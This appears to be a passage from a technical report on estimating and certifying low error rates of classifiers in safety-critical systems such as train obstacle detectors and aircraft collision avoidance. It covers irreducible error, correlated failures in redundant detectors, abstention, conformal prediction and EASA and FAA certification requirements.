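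Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated irreducible error for two categories by asking many people to label each image and averaging the share who chose the less popular answer. If 45 of 50 people see an obstacle, the image contributes 0.1 to the average. They sorted Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, into two groups and estimated an irreducible error of 3.5%. An ordinary network reached an error of 3.9% on the same labels. They also estimated the irreducible error in predicting a machine learning conference's acceptance decisions from reviewers' scores, which was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023.

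For CIFAR-10, the same method gave an impossible result, because a network's test error was lower than the estimated minimum. The people who supplied the repeated labels had seen only images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came largely from web searches for full-size pictures and so were more reliable. Human disagreement measures how hard an image is for people under the labelling conditions, and a network can do better. It also leaves out cases where people agree on the wrong label.

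*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects for this with one reliable label per image. The method sorts the images by how many people chose a category, then fits probabilities to the reliable labels, with the constraint that they never decrease along that order. The resulting estimates were much more plausible. The proof that the method works assumes that people's answers put the images in the right order, even if the share of people who chose the category is wrong as a probability.

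These estimates are too coarse for very low error rates. An image equally likely to belong to either class should contribute 0.5 to the estimate, but 50 answers rarely split exactly 25 to 25, so it contributes about 0.44 on average. Ushio and colleagues calculate that with about 50 answers per image, this effect could make the CIFAR-10 estimate too low by up to 0.28 percentage points. A team aiming for an error rate of 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) could not tell from such an estimate whether that was possible.

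### The effect on provable robustness

A network is provably robust on an image if a proof shows that it gives the correct answer for that image and for every slightly altered version. Zhang and Sun (2024) show in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that irreducible error also limits the share of images on which a network can be provably robust. No single answer is always correct for an ambiguous image, so no classifier can be robust on that image or on images very close to it. They also show that training for robustness amounts to learning from a blurred version of the data, in which the categories overlap at least as much as before.

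Zhang and Sun calculate that no network can be provably robust to tiny changes in each pixel on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images. The best method reached 62.84% in 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. The exact limit is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how images are distributed in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A simpler result in the same paper needs only the irreducible error, which they put at 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. It shows only that every network must fail to be robust on at least 3.4% to 5.8% of images. Most of the 32.51% of images excluded by the first calculation are therefore excluded because of the estimated distribution.

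### Lowering the irreducible error

Irreducible error depends on the sensor. Extra information can never raise it, because the best possible classifier can ignore whatever it does not need. Ishida and colleagues note that many Fashion-MNIST pictures are ambiguous at 28 by 28 pixels, although the larger originals are clear. In the example of shapes at dusk, a thermal camera that resolved 99% of the ambiguous cases would lower the irreducible error from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Taking several images as the train approaches would also help, but only if the train still had time to brake.

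Developers can also merge categories that require the same response. A train's detector will sometimes receive an image that could show either a person or a deer. If the train has to stop for both, a single category, "obstacle", removes that ambiguity. Similarly, an office that handles letters and memos the same way does not need a classifier that separates them.

### Consecutive frames and effective sample size

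Frames from one video carry much of the same information. *Pack and Detect* (2018) describes a standard test set of 176,126 frames from only 555 videos. From one frame to the next, the areas that contain objects overlap by 94.4% on average. If a network classified every frame correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.002% if the frames were independent, but 0.5% if each video counted as one test.

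The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would measure the error as precisely as the actual ones. For *n* frames in scenes of *m* frames each, it is

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same scene. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always gets a scene entirely right or entirely wrong.

A train's camera that takes ten images a second records a million frames in about 28 hours. If a scene lasts 20 seconds, these frames show 5,000 scenes of 200 frames each. With ρ at 0.9, the effective sample size is

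1,000,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.9) = about 5,600.

If the detector makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas a million independent images would give 3 × 10⁻⁶. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the million frames are equivalent to about 48,000 independent images.

A test without errors gives no estimate of ρ. Testers can do without one by counting scenes instead of frames and treating a scene as failed if the detector gets any frame in it wrong. If the scenes are of equal length, the share of wrong frames cannot exceed the share of failed scenes. No failures in 5,000 independent scenes therefore give an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ on the share of wrong frames, whatever the correlation within a scene. The scenes must still be independent, which is doubtful if they were all recorded on one sunny afternoon.

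Test images must also be independent of the training images. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP have a copy or near-copy in the training set, often the same form with different entries. If a network got all of these pages right and 3% of the others wrong, its test error would be about 2%, but it would misclassify 3% of pages that were new to it. A new random split does not help, because the copies are spread through the collection. Developers have to remove the copies or put all related examples in the same set, either training or test. For video, this means putting each journey entirely in one set.

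### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the data came from and the conditions of use. Suppose an obstacle detector is wrong on 0.01% of images in clear weather and 1% in snow. If 1% of the test images show snow, its error rate in the test is about 0.02%. On a mountain line where 30% of the images show snow, the same detector has an error rate of about 0.31%, roughly fifteen times as high. A larger test with the same share of snow would measure the lower rate more precisely but would not improve the estimate for the mountain line.

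A general inequality shows how sensitive low bounds are to such changes:

error in use ≤ error under test conditions + *d*.

The distance *d* is the largest amount by which the probability of any group of inputs differs between the two sets of conditions. This inequality alone can carry over a bound of 10⁻⁶ only if *d* is well below one in a million, and nobody can check that for camera images. The inequality covers the worst case, in which the detector fails on every kind of image that has become more common. Many changes do less harm, but the tests already done cannot show which ones.

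Long tests make the problem worse because conditions have more time to change. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates that testing two perception systems with nearly unrelated errors would take at least 15 billion frames, and questions whether such testing is viable when time and place change.

Measured losses of accuracy range from about 2 percentage points to more than 30.

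| Change | Classifiers | Accuracy lost, in points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents from another source | Image-only networks | 16 to 28 | Larson and Leach |
| Documents from another source | Text-only networks | 3 to 4 | Larson and Leach |
| Different text-recognition software | Networks that use text and images | 4.1 to 8.3 | Larson and Leach |
| Toys and drawings in place of typical photographs | EfficientNetV2 | 9.8 | Volkov and colleagues |
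| Toys and drawings in place of typical photographs | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | Volkov and colleagues |
| Single objects cut out of their surroundings | EVA-02 | 33.5 | Volkov and colleagues |

Part of the loss on documents may come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer only in one collection. The RVL-CDIP pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and 92% of them carry identification codes. Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on features of these codes, and it identified the correct document type out of 16 for 69% of pages. When they removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. Testing on held-out pages from the same archive could not reveal the problem, because those pages carry the codes too.

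### Rare situations missing from the data

A single rare situation can account for nearly all of a good detector's errors. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in a million, except that it always misses trees covered in ice, which make up one obstacle in 10,000. Its overall miss rate is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 1 = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

The icy trees cause 99% of the misses, so halving the miss rate on everything else would reduce total misses by only 0.5%.

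Whether a test reveals this depends on where its images come from. If 30,000 obstacles are drawn at random from real operation, there is a 95% chance that at least one is an icy tree. Even if none is, the upper bound of 10⁻⁴ is very close to the true miss rate. But if all the images come from the summer, even 3 million obstacles will probably include no icy tree. The detector would then make about three errors, giving an upper bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, about one-fortieth of its true miss rate.

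The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input belongs to a kind not yet seen. It is roughly the share of inputs in the collection whose kind appears exactly once. If 40 of 100,000 test images each show a kind of scene that appears in no other test image, about four in 10,000 future images will show a kind of scene missing from the test set. The detector may handle many of these correctly, but the test contains no direct evidence about them. The estimate requires a sensible way to divide scenes into kinds, and it covers only the conditions that the collection came from, so an estimate based on summer images does not account for icy scenes.

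### Stating the domain of use

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by limiting where the bound applies. They specify a domain of use, defined by, for example, particular railway lines, a camera model, a range of speeds and light levels, and no heavy snow. The system must then recognise when it has left the domain and stop relying on the classifier.

This works only if the system detects nearly every departure from the domain. Suppose fog is outside the domain and occurs 5% of the time, and a fog sensor misses 1% of it. The classifier then operates in undetected fog 0.05% of the time. If the upper bound on its error inside the domain is 10⁻⁴ and it might always fail in fog, its error in operation could be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁴.

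The mix of conditions inside the domain can still change from season to season, so testers can require the classifier to pass in each condition separately. With 20 combinations of weather and light and a miss-rate limit of 10⁻⁴, they need 30,000 obstacles without a miss in each combination, or 600,000 in all. The limit then holds for any mix of the 20. They need no correction for the number of combinations, because a classifier that exceeds the limit in any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test.

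Both measures require the developers to list every factor that matters. Someone describing the domain of a document classifier might list languages, scan quality and page sizes, but would probably not think of identification codes.

### Reweighting test results

If developers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can reweight the old test results, as in importance sampling. Snow is 30 times as common on the mountain line as in the test, so each snow image counts 30 times.

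The few snow images in the test largely determine the error bound for the mountain line. A test of 10,000 images with 1% snow contains only 100 snow images. If the detector makes no errors on the test, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.03% under test conditions. On the mountain line, where 30% of images contain snow, the bound is 0.9%, because the detector could still be wrong on up to 3% of snow images. Testing about 3,000 more snow images without an error would lower this bound to roughly 0.03%.

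Reweighting assumes that the test included every condition that occurs in use, since no weight can make up for a missing one. It also assumes that the detector's error within each condition has stayed the same. This second assumption fails if the snow on the mountain line is deeper than in the test, or if the correct answers change, for example when a railway introduces a new design of sign.

### Monitoring in operation

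Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody predicted. One method compares incoming images with the test images and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It needs no labels, but it assumes that harmful changes alter whatever the monitor measures. A monitor that tracks average brightness or the mix of detected objects would not detect a new situation that affects one image in 10,000. Monitoring the classifier's uncertainty can also fail. Larson and Leach found that the ability of image-only models to recognise pages outside their categories fell towards chance on documents from new sources.

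Counting actual errors is more direct, but it reveals a problem only after the errors have happened. If each train encounters one obstacle every 1,000 hours, the example fleet of 1,000 trains encounters 5,000 a year. On average, it misses one every two years at a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, and five a year if the rate rises to 10⁻³. Three misses within a year would be strong evidence of a change, because a fleet at the old rate would have three or more in only about 1.4% of years. The count is complete only if somebody records every miss, including those that caused no accident.

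## Designing the system so that the classifier may err more often

Engineers can help a system meet its safety target without lowering the classifier's error rate, by changing the rest of the system so that fewer errors cause harm. They can point several detectors at the same track, send doubtful images to a person, or have a computer check every possible input in advance if there are few enough.

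### Six detectors on one train

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate that a driverless freight train could meet its target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour with detectors that each miss one obstacle in 25. Their design uses three modules, each containing two detectors with separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One detector in each module uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either of its detectors does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six detectors miss it.

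The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that the channels fail independently, and that an obstacle or a degraded camera image occurs twice a day, or 1/12 times per hour:

one module misses: 0.04² = 0.0016

all three modules miss: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 1/12 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

With three modules, the hazard rate is about 300 times lower than the limit. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs). Two modules would have a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still twice the limit, so the train needs the third.

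With six independent channels, each could miss as many as 10% of obstacles, while a single detector could miss only 1.2 in a million. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, reducing a single detector's miss rate from 4% to that level would take about 10¹⁵ times as much training data, which is impossible to obtain. If the assumption of independence were true, adding five detectors would make that extra data unnecessary.

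The drawback of this design is more false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. The train brakes whenever any one of the six channels reports an obstacle. If each channel raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

Gleirscher and colleagues limit their conclusion to train speeds of up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera detection at higher speeds. For the same reason, Peleska and colleagues do not think it is feasible today to assure the safety of driverless high-speed passenger trains on open lines.

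### What happens without independence

If the channels are not independent, we can be certain only that all six miss the same obstacle no more often than the best channel misses one. With a miss rate of 4%, this guarantees a hazard rate of at most 0.0033 per hour, which is 33,000 times the target. The system meets the target only if at most about one in 33,000 of the obstacles that one channel misses are also missed by all five others.

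Channels can fail together even if separate teams build them and they share no parts, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, credit Eckhardt and Lee with the theory behind this. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly built channel misses obstacle *x*. The probability that *k* separately built channels all miss is then

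P(all *k* miss) = average over all obstacles *x* of θ(*x*)ᵏ.

The probability that all channels miss an obstacle equals the product of their individual miss rates only if every obstacle is equally hard to detect. Suppose vegetation half hides 2% of obstacles, and each channel misses half of those and 3% of the rest. Each channel's overall miss rate is still about 4%. But all six channels miss one in 64 of the half-hidden obstacles, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ of all obstacles. The hazard rate is then 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 260 times the target, even though the channels err independently on obstacles of equal difficulty.

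Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy is a valid argument only for random hardware faults, which tend to occur at unrelated times on separate circuit boards. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that independence between the two channels' image-processing parts needs evidence, and they propose a method for testing it. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of marks are statistically independent. They report no results from this method.

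The proposed test does not measure whether two detectors fail together. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their marks would be related even if they never failed together. Detectors that rely on different pixels could still both miss a grey object on grey ballast.

Engineers could instead count the obstacles that all six channels miss together. To confirm with 95% confidence that this happens with at most 1.2 obstacles in a million, they would have to test 2.5 million obstacles without one such miss, as many as they would need to confirm the same rate for a single detector.

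Redundancy can therefore reduce the error, but not the number of tests needed to show that the error is small. It is still useful when engineers test the combined system as one classifier, because the bound then holds however strongly the channels depend on one another. If at least one of the six channels detects each of 30,000 test obstacles, the upper bound on the system's miss rate is 10⁻⁴, which is low enough for a line with one obstacle every 1,000 hours. A single channel with a miss rate of 4% would miss about 1,200 of those obstacles.

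Successive images from one camera raise the same problem. Pai's sign detector can miss a sign in 12.4% of single images and still stay within the budget for lost signs, 0.02%, provided that its twelve images of each sign are independent. If they instead behave like six independent pairs, with the detector right or wrong on both images of a pair, the tolerable miss rate falls to 6.2%. With four groups of three images, it is 3.7%. If the detector gets all twelve images right or all twelve wrong, the eleven extra images contribute nothing, and the tolerable miss rate equals the budget of 0.02%, which is 620 times lower than 12.4%.

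### How often separately built systems fail together

The classic measurement, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used ordinary programs. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

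The shared faults were not confined to one university. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They conclude only that redundancy may give less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

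Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. The programs again failed together more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average and a group failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group would have averaged less than one failure.

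The average combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 415 times each on average, more than the average single program. Voting removed the errors when the three programs had different faults but not when they shared one, and only the tests showed which groups shared a fault.

Neural networks given the same images also share many errors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five detectors of different designs on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The first detector made at least one mistake in 31.1% of the images, and all five made mistakes in 22.9%. If five detectors each had the first one's error rate and erred independently, all five would be wrong in only 0.3% of the images. The published figures imply that the second detector was wrong in 93%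 of the images that the first got wrong.

Counting errors by image is strict, because two detectors can both fail on an image by missing different objects. When Nagao and Machida counted by object instead, one detector erred on 19.4% of objects, and all five erred together on 4.4%. Differences in design reduced the number of shared errors. Two versions of the same network family, YOLO, both erred on about 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for a pair of unrelated designs. Giving one network the views from five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart, left errors on 9.7% of objects.

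Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*) trained five networks to recognise skin diseases from magnified photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how many images all five would misclassify by chance, the researchers shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. Each shuffle produced between zero and three such images.

| Study | Joint failures | Observed | Expected if independent |
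|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Tests failed by two or more of 27 programs | 1,255 | about 126 (calculated) |
| Ron and colleagues | Tests failed by two or more of 48 programs | 429 | 115 |
| Nagao and Machida | Images that the first two detectors both got wrong | 29.0% | 12.3% (calculated) |
| Cino and colleagues | Images that all five networks misclassified | 823 | 0 to 3 |

Even very different kinds of classifier can fail on the same inputs. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, compared ten methods, from decision trees to recent neural networks, on an aerial image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths of light per pixel. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in each of five training runs. If each method were wrong on 20% of pixels and the errors were independent, the chance of finding even one pixel that all ten got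 wrong would be 0.4%. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on the shared pixels came from confusing the same two types of land cover. These two types never lie next to each other in the image, so the researchers attribute the errors to similar spectra.

Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time in another. This agreement was higher between more accurate models. The figures may not hold for image classifiers, but the finding is a reason for caution about any system that treats agreement between models as a sign of correctness.

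If the image itself causes a shared error, another network given the same image is unlikely to remove it, but a sensor that measures something else has a better chance. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A person in dark clothing is hard for any camera to detect at night but reflects radar just as strongly as during the day. Heavy snow or a very small object could still defeat several kinds of sensor at once, so the engineers would have to count joint misses here too.

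### Letting the classifier decline

With abstention, the classifier answers only when its confidence score is high enough and hands over the rest of the cases. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Developers can bound the selective error in the same way as the ordinary error. They fix a few thresholds for the confidence score in advance, count the errors above each threshold on held-out data, and calculate the binomial bound for each. They divide the accepted risk of a wrong bound among the thresholds, as they would among several versions of a network tested on the same images, so that the guarantee covers whichever threshold they choose.

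Suppose a network that reads X-rays is wrong on 5% of 20,000 test images, and that most of its errors have low confidence scores. With four thresholds and 95% confidence for all of them together, the results might be:

| Images answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 5% | 5.4% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 160 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
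| 6,000 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0.07% |

A hospital that needed an error below 0.25% could use the third threshold and have doctors read the other half of the images.

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar calculation to correct the confidence scores, which are often too high. The method sorts held-out examples into bins by score and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of correct answers in each bin. With ten bins and 95% confidence overall, if a bin has 1,000 examples and no errors, the guarantee is that at most 0.6% of future answers in that bin are wrong. A robot could then keep moving only while the guaranteed accuracy is high enough, and otherwise stop and ask for help. Like any test-set bound, the guarantee doesn't cover attacks or changed conditions.

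Very low error rates are still hard to reach. For the X-ray network to reach a selective error of 10⁻⁴ at 50% coverage, it would have to decline 999 of every 1,000 images it would otherwise get wrong. Demonstrating that with the four thresholds would take about 88,000 test images, with no errors among the 44,000 it answered. Confidence scores seldom separate right from wrong answers that well. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues cite a finding that many neural networks almost always give high confidence on inputs far from their training data, as an unfamiliar obstacle would be.

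### What happens to the declined cases

Declining only moves a case elsewhere, so the error of the whole system is

coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × error of the fallback on declined cases.

The fallback receives the hardest cases, and its error on them may be much higher than its average error. Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the images that the networks had misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the correctly classified images and 0.08 on the misclassified ones. They also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images, and some images were too blurred to diagnose.

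The researchers chose these images because the networks had misclassified them, not because the networks had declined to classify them, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a hospital that assumed its doctors would be as accurate on declined images as they are on average would probably underestimate the system's error. A better fallback adds new information, such as a sharper photograph or a biopsy.

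A machine can also fall back on a safe action when its classifier declines to decide. Zoppi and colleagues give the example of railways, where a component that stops responding already leads the system to a safe state. If a train stops whenever its detector declines, declining cannot make it hit anything, but the detector must decline rarely or the train will stop too often. If the detector made one decision a second and declined one in 1,000, the train would stop 3.6 times an hour.

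An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car on a motorway can cause a crash by braking. Zoppi and colleagues' definitions show what abstention does when there is no safe fallback. Let ε be the classifier's original error rate, and divide it into wrong answers that the system withholds, φₘ, and wrong answers that it still gives, ε_w. Let φ_c be the share of inputs for which it withholds a correct answer. If a missing answer is as dangerous as a wrong one, the rate of dangerous outcomes is

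ε_w + φₘ + φ_c = ε + φ_c.

If withholding an answer is as dangerous as giving a wrong one, letting the classifier abstain never lowers the rate of dangerous outcomes. At 50% coverage, the X-ray network withholds correct answers for about 45% of all images, so dangerous outcomes would rise from 5% to 50%. The classifier in such a system has to answer every time, at its ordinary error rate, unless another source, such as a second sensor or an alert pilot, can take over quickly enough.

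### Conformal prediction

A classifier can return a set of possible answers instead of declining to answer. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they omit the correct answer in at most a fraction α of cases. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to finding signals beside French railway lines.

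The method needs *n* labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, the developers calculate a nonconformity score, which is high when the network rated the correct answer as unlikely. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the cutoff is the 990th score. A train could brake whenever the set included "obstacle", even if it also included "clear track".

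The method works with any network and any distribution of inputs, but it needs enough examples. If *n* is less than 1/α − 1, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the set must contain every answer. To limit misses to one in 10,000, the developers need at least 9,999 images of obstacles. With exactly that number, the cutoff is the highest score, which belongs to the least recognisable obstacle, and the detector must raise an alarm for anything that looks at least as much like an obstacle as that one does. A single obstacle almost hidden by fog could therefore cause alarms on much of the clear track.

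The rule of three would require 30,000 obstacles for the same limit. Conformal prediction appears to need only a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. Andéol and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, each with new calibration examples. For a particular set of 9,999 obstacles, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of being above 10⁻⁴ and a 5% chance of being above 3 × 10⁻⁴.

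For objects in an image, the set of answers becomes an enlarged box. Andéol and colleagues compare the detector's boxes with the true positions of the signals and add a margin wide enough to contain the whole signal in the required share of cases. A second method, conformal risk control, replaces the yes-or-no question with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a signal's pixels that lie outside the boxes. It chooses the smallest margin for which

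[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × average loss + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Their collection has 3,414 images from 41 videos, taken at least five seconds apart to reduce the correlation between them. Even if the researchers used every image for calibration, α could not go below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The guarantee for individual boxes also applies only to signals that the detector found. If the detector misses a signal completely, there is no box to enlarge, so a train would still need a separate bound on the miss rate.

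### Checking every possible input

When a classifier has few enough possible inputs, developers can check all of them and correct every error. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for simplified versions of ACAS X, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions. ACAS X uses a precomputed table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of quantities such as distance, direction and time to closest approach. Even a much reduced version of the table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes.

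A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space. Christensen and colleagues train networks on the entire table, then run them on every entry and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. The networks and the stored corrections form a Safety Net. In operation, the system first looks for a stored correction and uses the network's answer only if there is none.

| System | Table entries | Network correct | Stored corrections | Total size |
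|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 2.2 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 (calculated) | 4.8 MB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 810,000 (calculated) | 223 MB |

The combined system agrees with the table on every entry. This covers all the inputs rather than a sample, so it requires no confidence level or held-out test. Overfitting is harmless because the network never handles an entry outside its training data. A less accurate network would be equally safe but would need more memory for corrections, which already take up 99% of the vertical system.

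The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft can be at any distance and angle, and the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, so its advice between grid points can differ from this system's. An earlier study by Damour and colleagues divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network's advice throughout each one, which extends the guarantee to the space between points. Both approaches assume that the table is correct.

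Each part of the simplified table in Christensen and colleagues' experiment has 53,792 entries. They estimate that each part of the full ACAS X table for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion, which is still few enough for a computer to go through.

This method is infeasible for camera images. A black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions, and checking a trillion of them a second would take 40 billion years. The number of possible colour images of 1,280 by 720 pixels has more than six million digits. There is also no table of correct answers to check them against, because people have to label each image. Storing the correct label for a misclassified photograph would correct only that photograph, which the camera will almost certainly never record exactly again. Rounding to the nearest stored image does not help, since two images can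 be close in pixel values and show different things.

Engineers can exhaustively check the part of a system that comes after the camera. ACAS X works with a handful of numbers, and in the design that Christensen and colleagues adopt, the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. If a camera and a neural network supplied those numbers instead, the Safety Net would still give the table's advice for the numbers it received, but those numbers could give the wrong position for the other aircraft.

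## What regulators ask for and what fielded systems achieve

Manufacturers have to persuade regulators that their classifiers are safe enough, and the evidence regulators accept varies by industry. Aviation authorities want to see how developers built a network as well as how often it is wrong. Medical regulators have accepted clinical trials with fewer than a thousand patients. Crash records for driverless cars cover hundreds of millions of miles, while railways have hardly any evidence from systems in service.

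### What EASA asks for

The European aviation regulator, EASA, set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper is not yet binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. These papers are based on learning assurance, which EASA began to develop with the Swiss company Daedalean. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, much as programmers show that they have reviewed and tested their code.

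Objective LM-04 in the EASA paper reads in full, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits, with a stated confidence, the gap between the error measured during development and the error in operation. EASA sets neither the size of the gap nor the confidence, so applicants must derive both from their own system's safety target.

The agency concedes that training-set bounds for neural networks are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It doesn't rule out applicants using tighter ones in future. Until then it allows test-set bounds, so an applicant can meet LM-04 by counting errors on held-out images.

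Two later objectives are for applicants to measure the trained network's performance on the test data and pass the result to the safety assessment (LM-09), and to verify the promised bound on the test data (LM-14). The LM-14 check is informative if the bound was computed from the training data and is reasonably low. A vacuous bound, of 100% or more, would always pass because no measured error can exceed 100%. If the bound was computed from the test data, checking it against the same data adds nothing, and applicants would need a second test set.

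EASA's data requirements match the assumptions behind a test-set bound. The examples should be independent and follow the distribution met in operation, and the test set should share no examples with the training data. If developers return to training after a poor test result, they may need a new test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) add in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, that developers may evaluate several networks on one test set only with careful controls.

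EASA also wants tests to cover every pair of operating parameters, such as each type of weather with each time of day. With ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, there are 45 pairs and 4,500 combinations. Covering all ten parameters at once would mean ten billion combinations. Images chosen to fill the 4,500 combinations are not a random sample of flights, so developers have to weight the results by how often each combination occurs, or keep a separate random sample for the bound.

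EASA also asks applicants to run the test set again on the installed version of the network and explain any difference in performance.

### Which functions may use a network

Aviation standards grade equipment by how severe the effects of a failure could be: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B. They add that it will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before installation.

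This cut-off falls roughly where testing stops being practical, though regulators may not have chosen it for that reason. For a function that a large airliner needs once an hour, confirming the level C limit takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and confirming the level B limit would take 30 million.

The industry standard on how manufacturers should comply is still unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month the committee still expected to publish in June 2026, according to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December and supporting documents due in June 2027. The first edition will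 cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

Under the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step of a rulemaking task and says a second proposal, due in 2026, will add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on a new issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations with no person present.

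In the United States, the FAA started from individual applications instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, and Collins chose the function because a failure would be minor (level D). The company documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which settles what evidence will show compliance. The published account gives no error rate.

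The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished network. It has told industry that it wants requirements for six properties: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. An expected error with a stated level of confidence is close to an upper bound.

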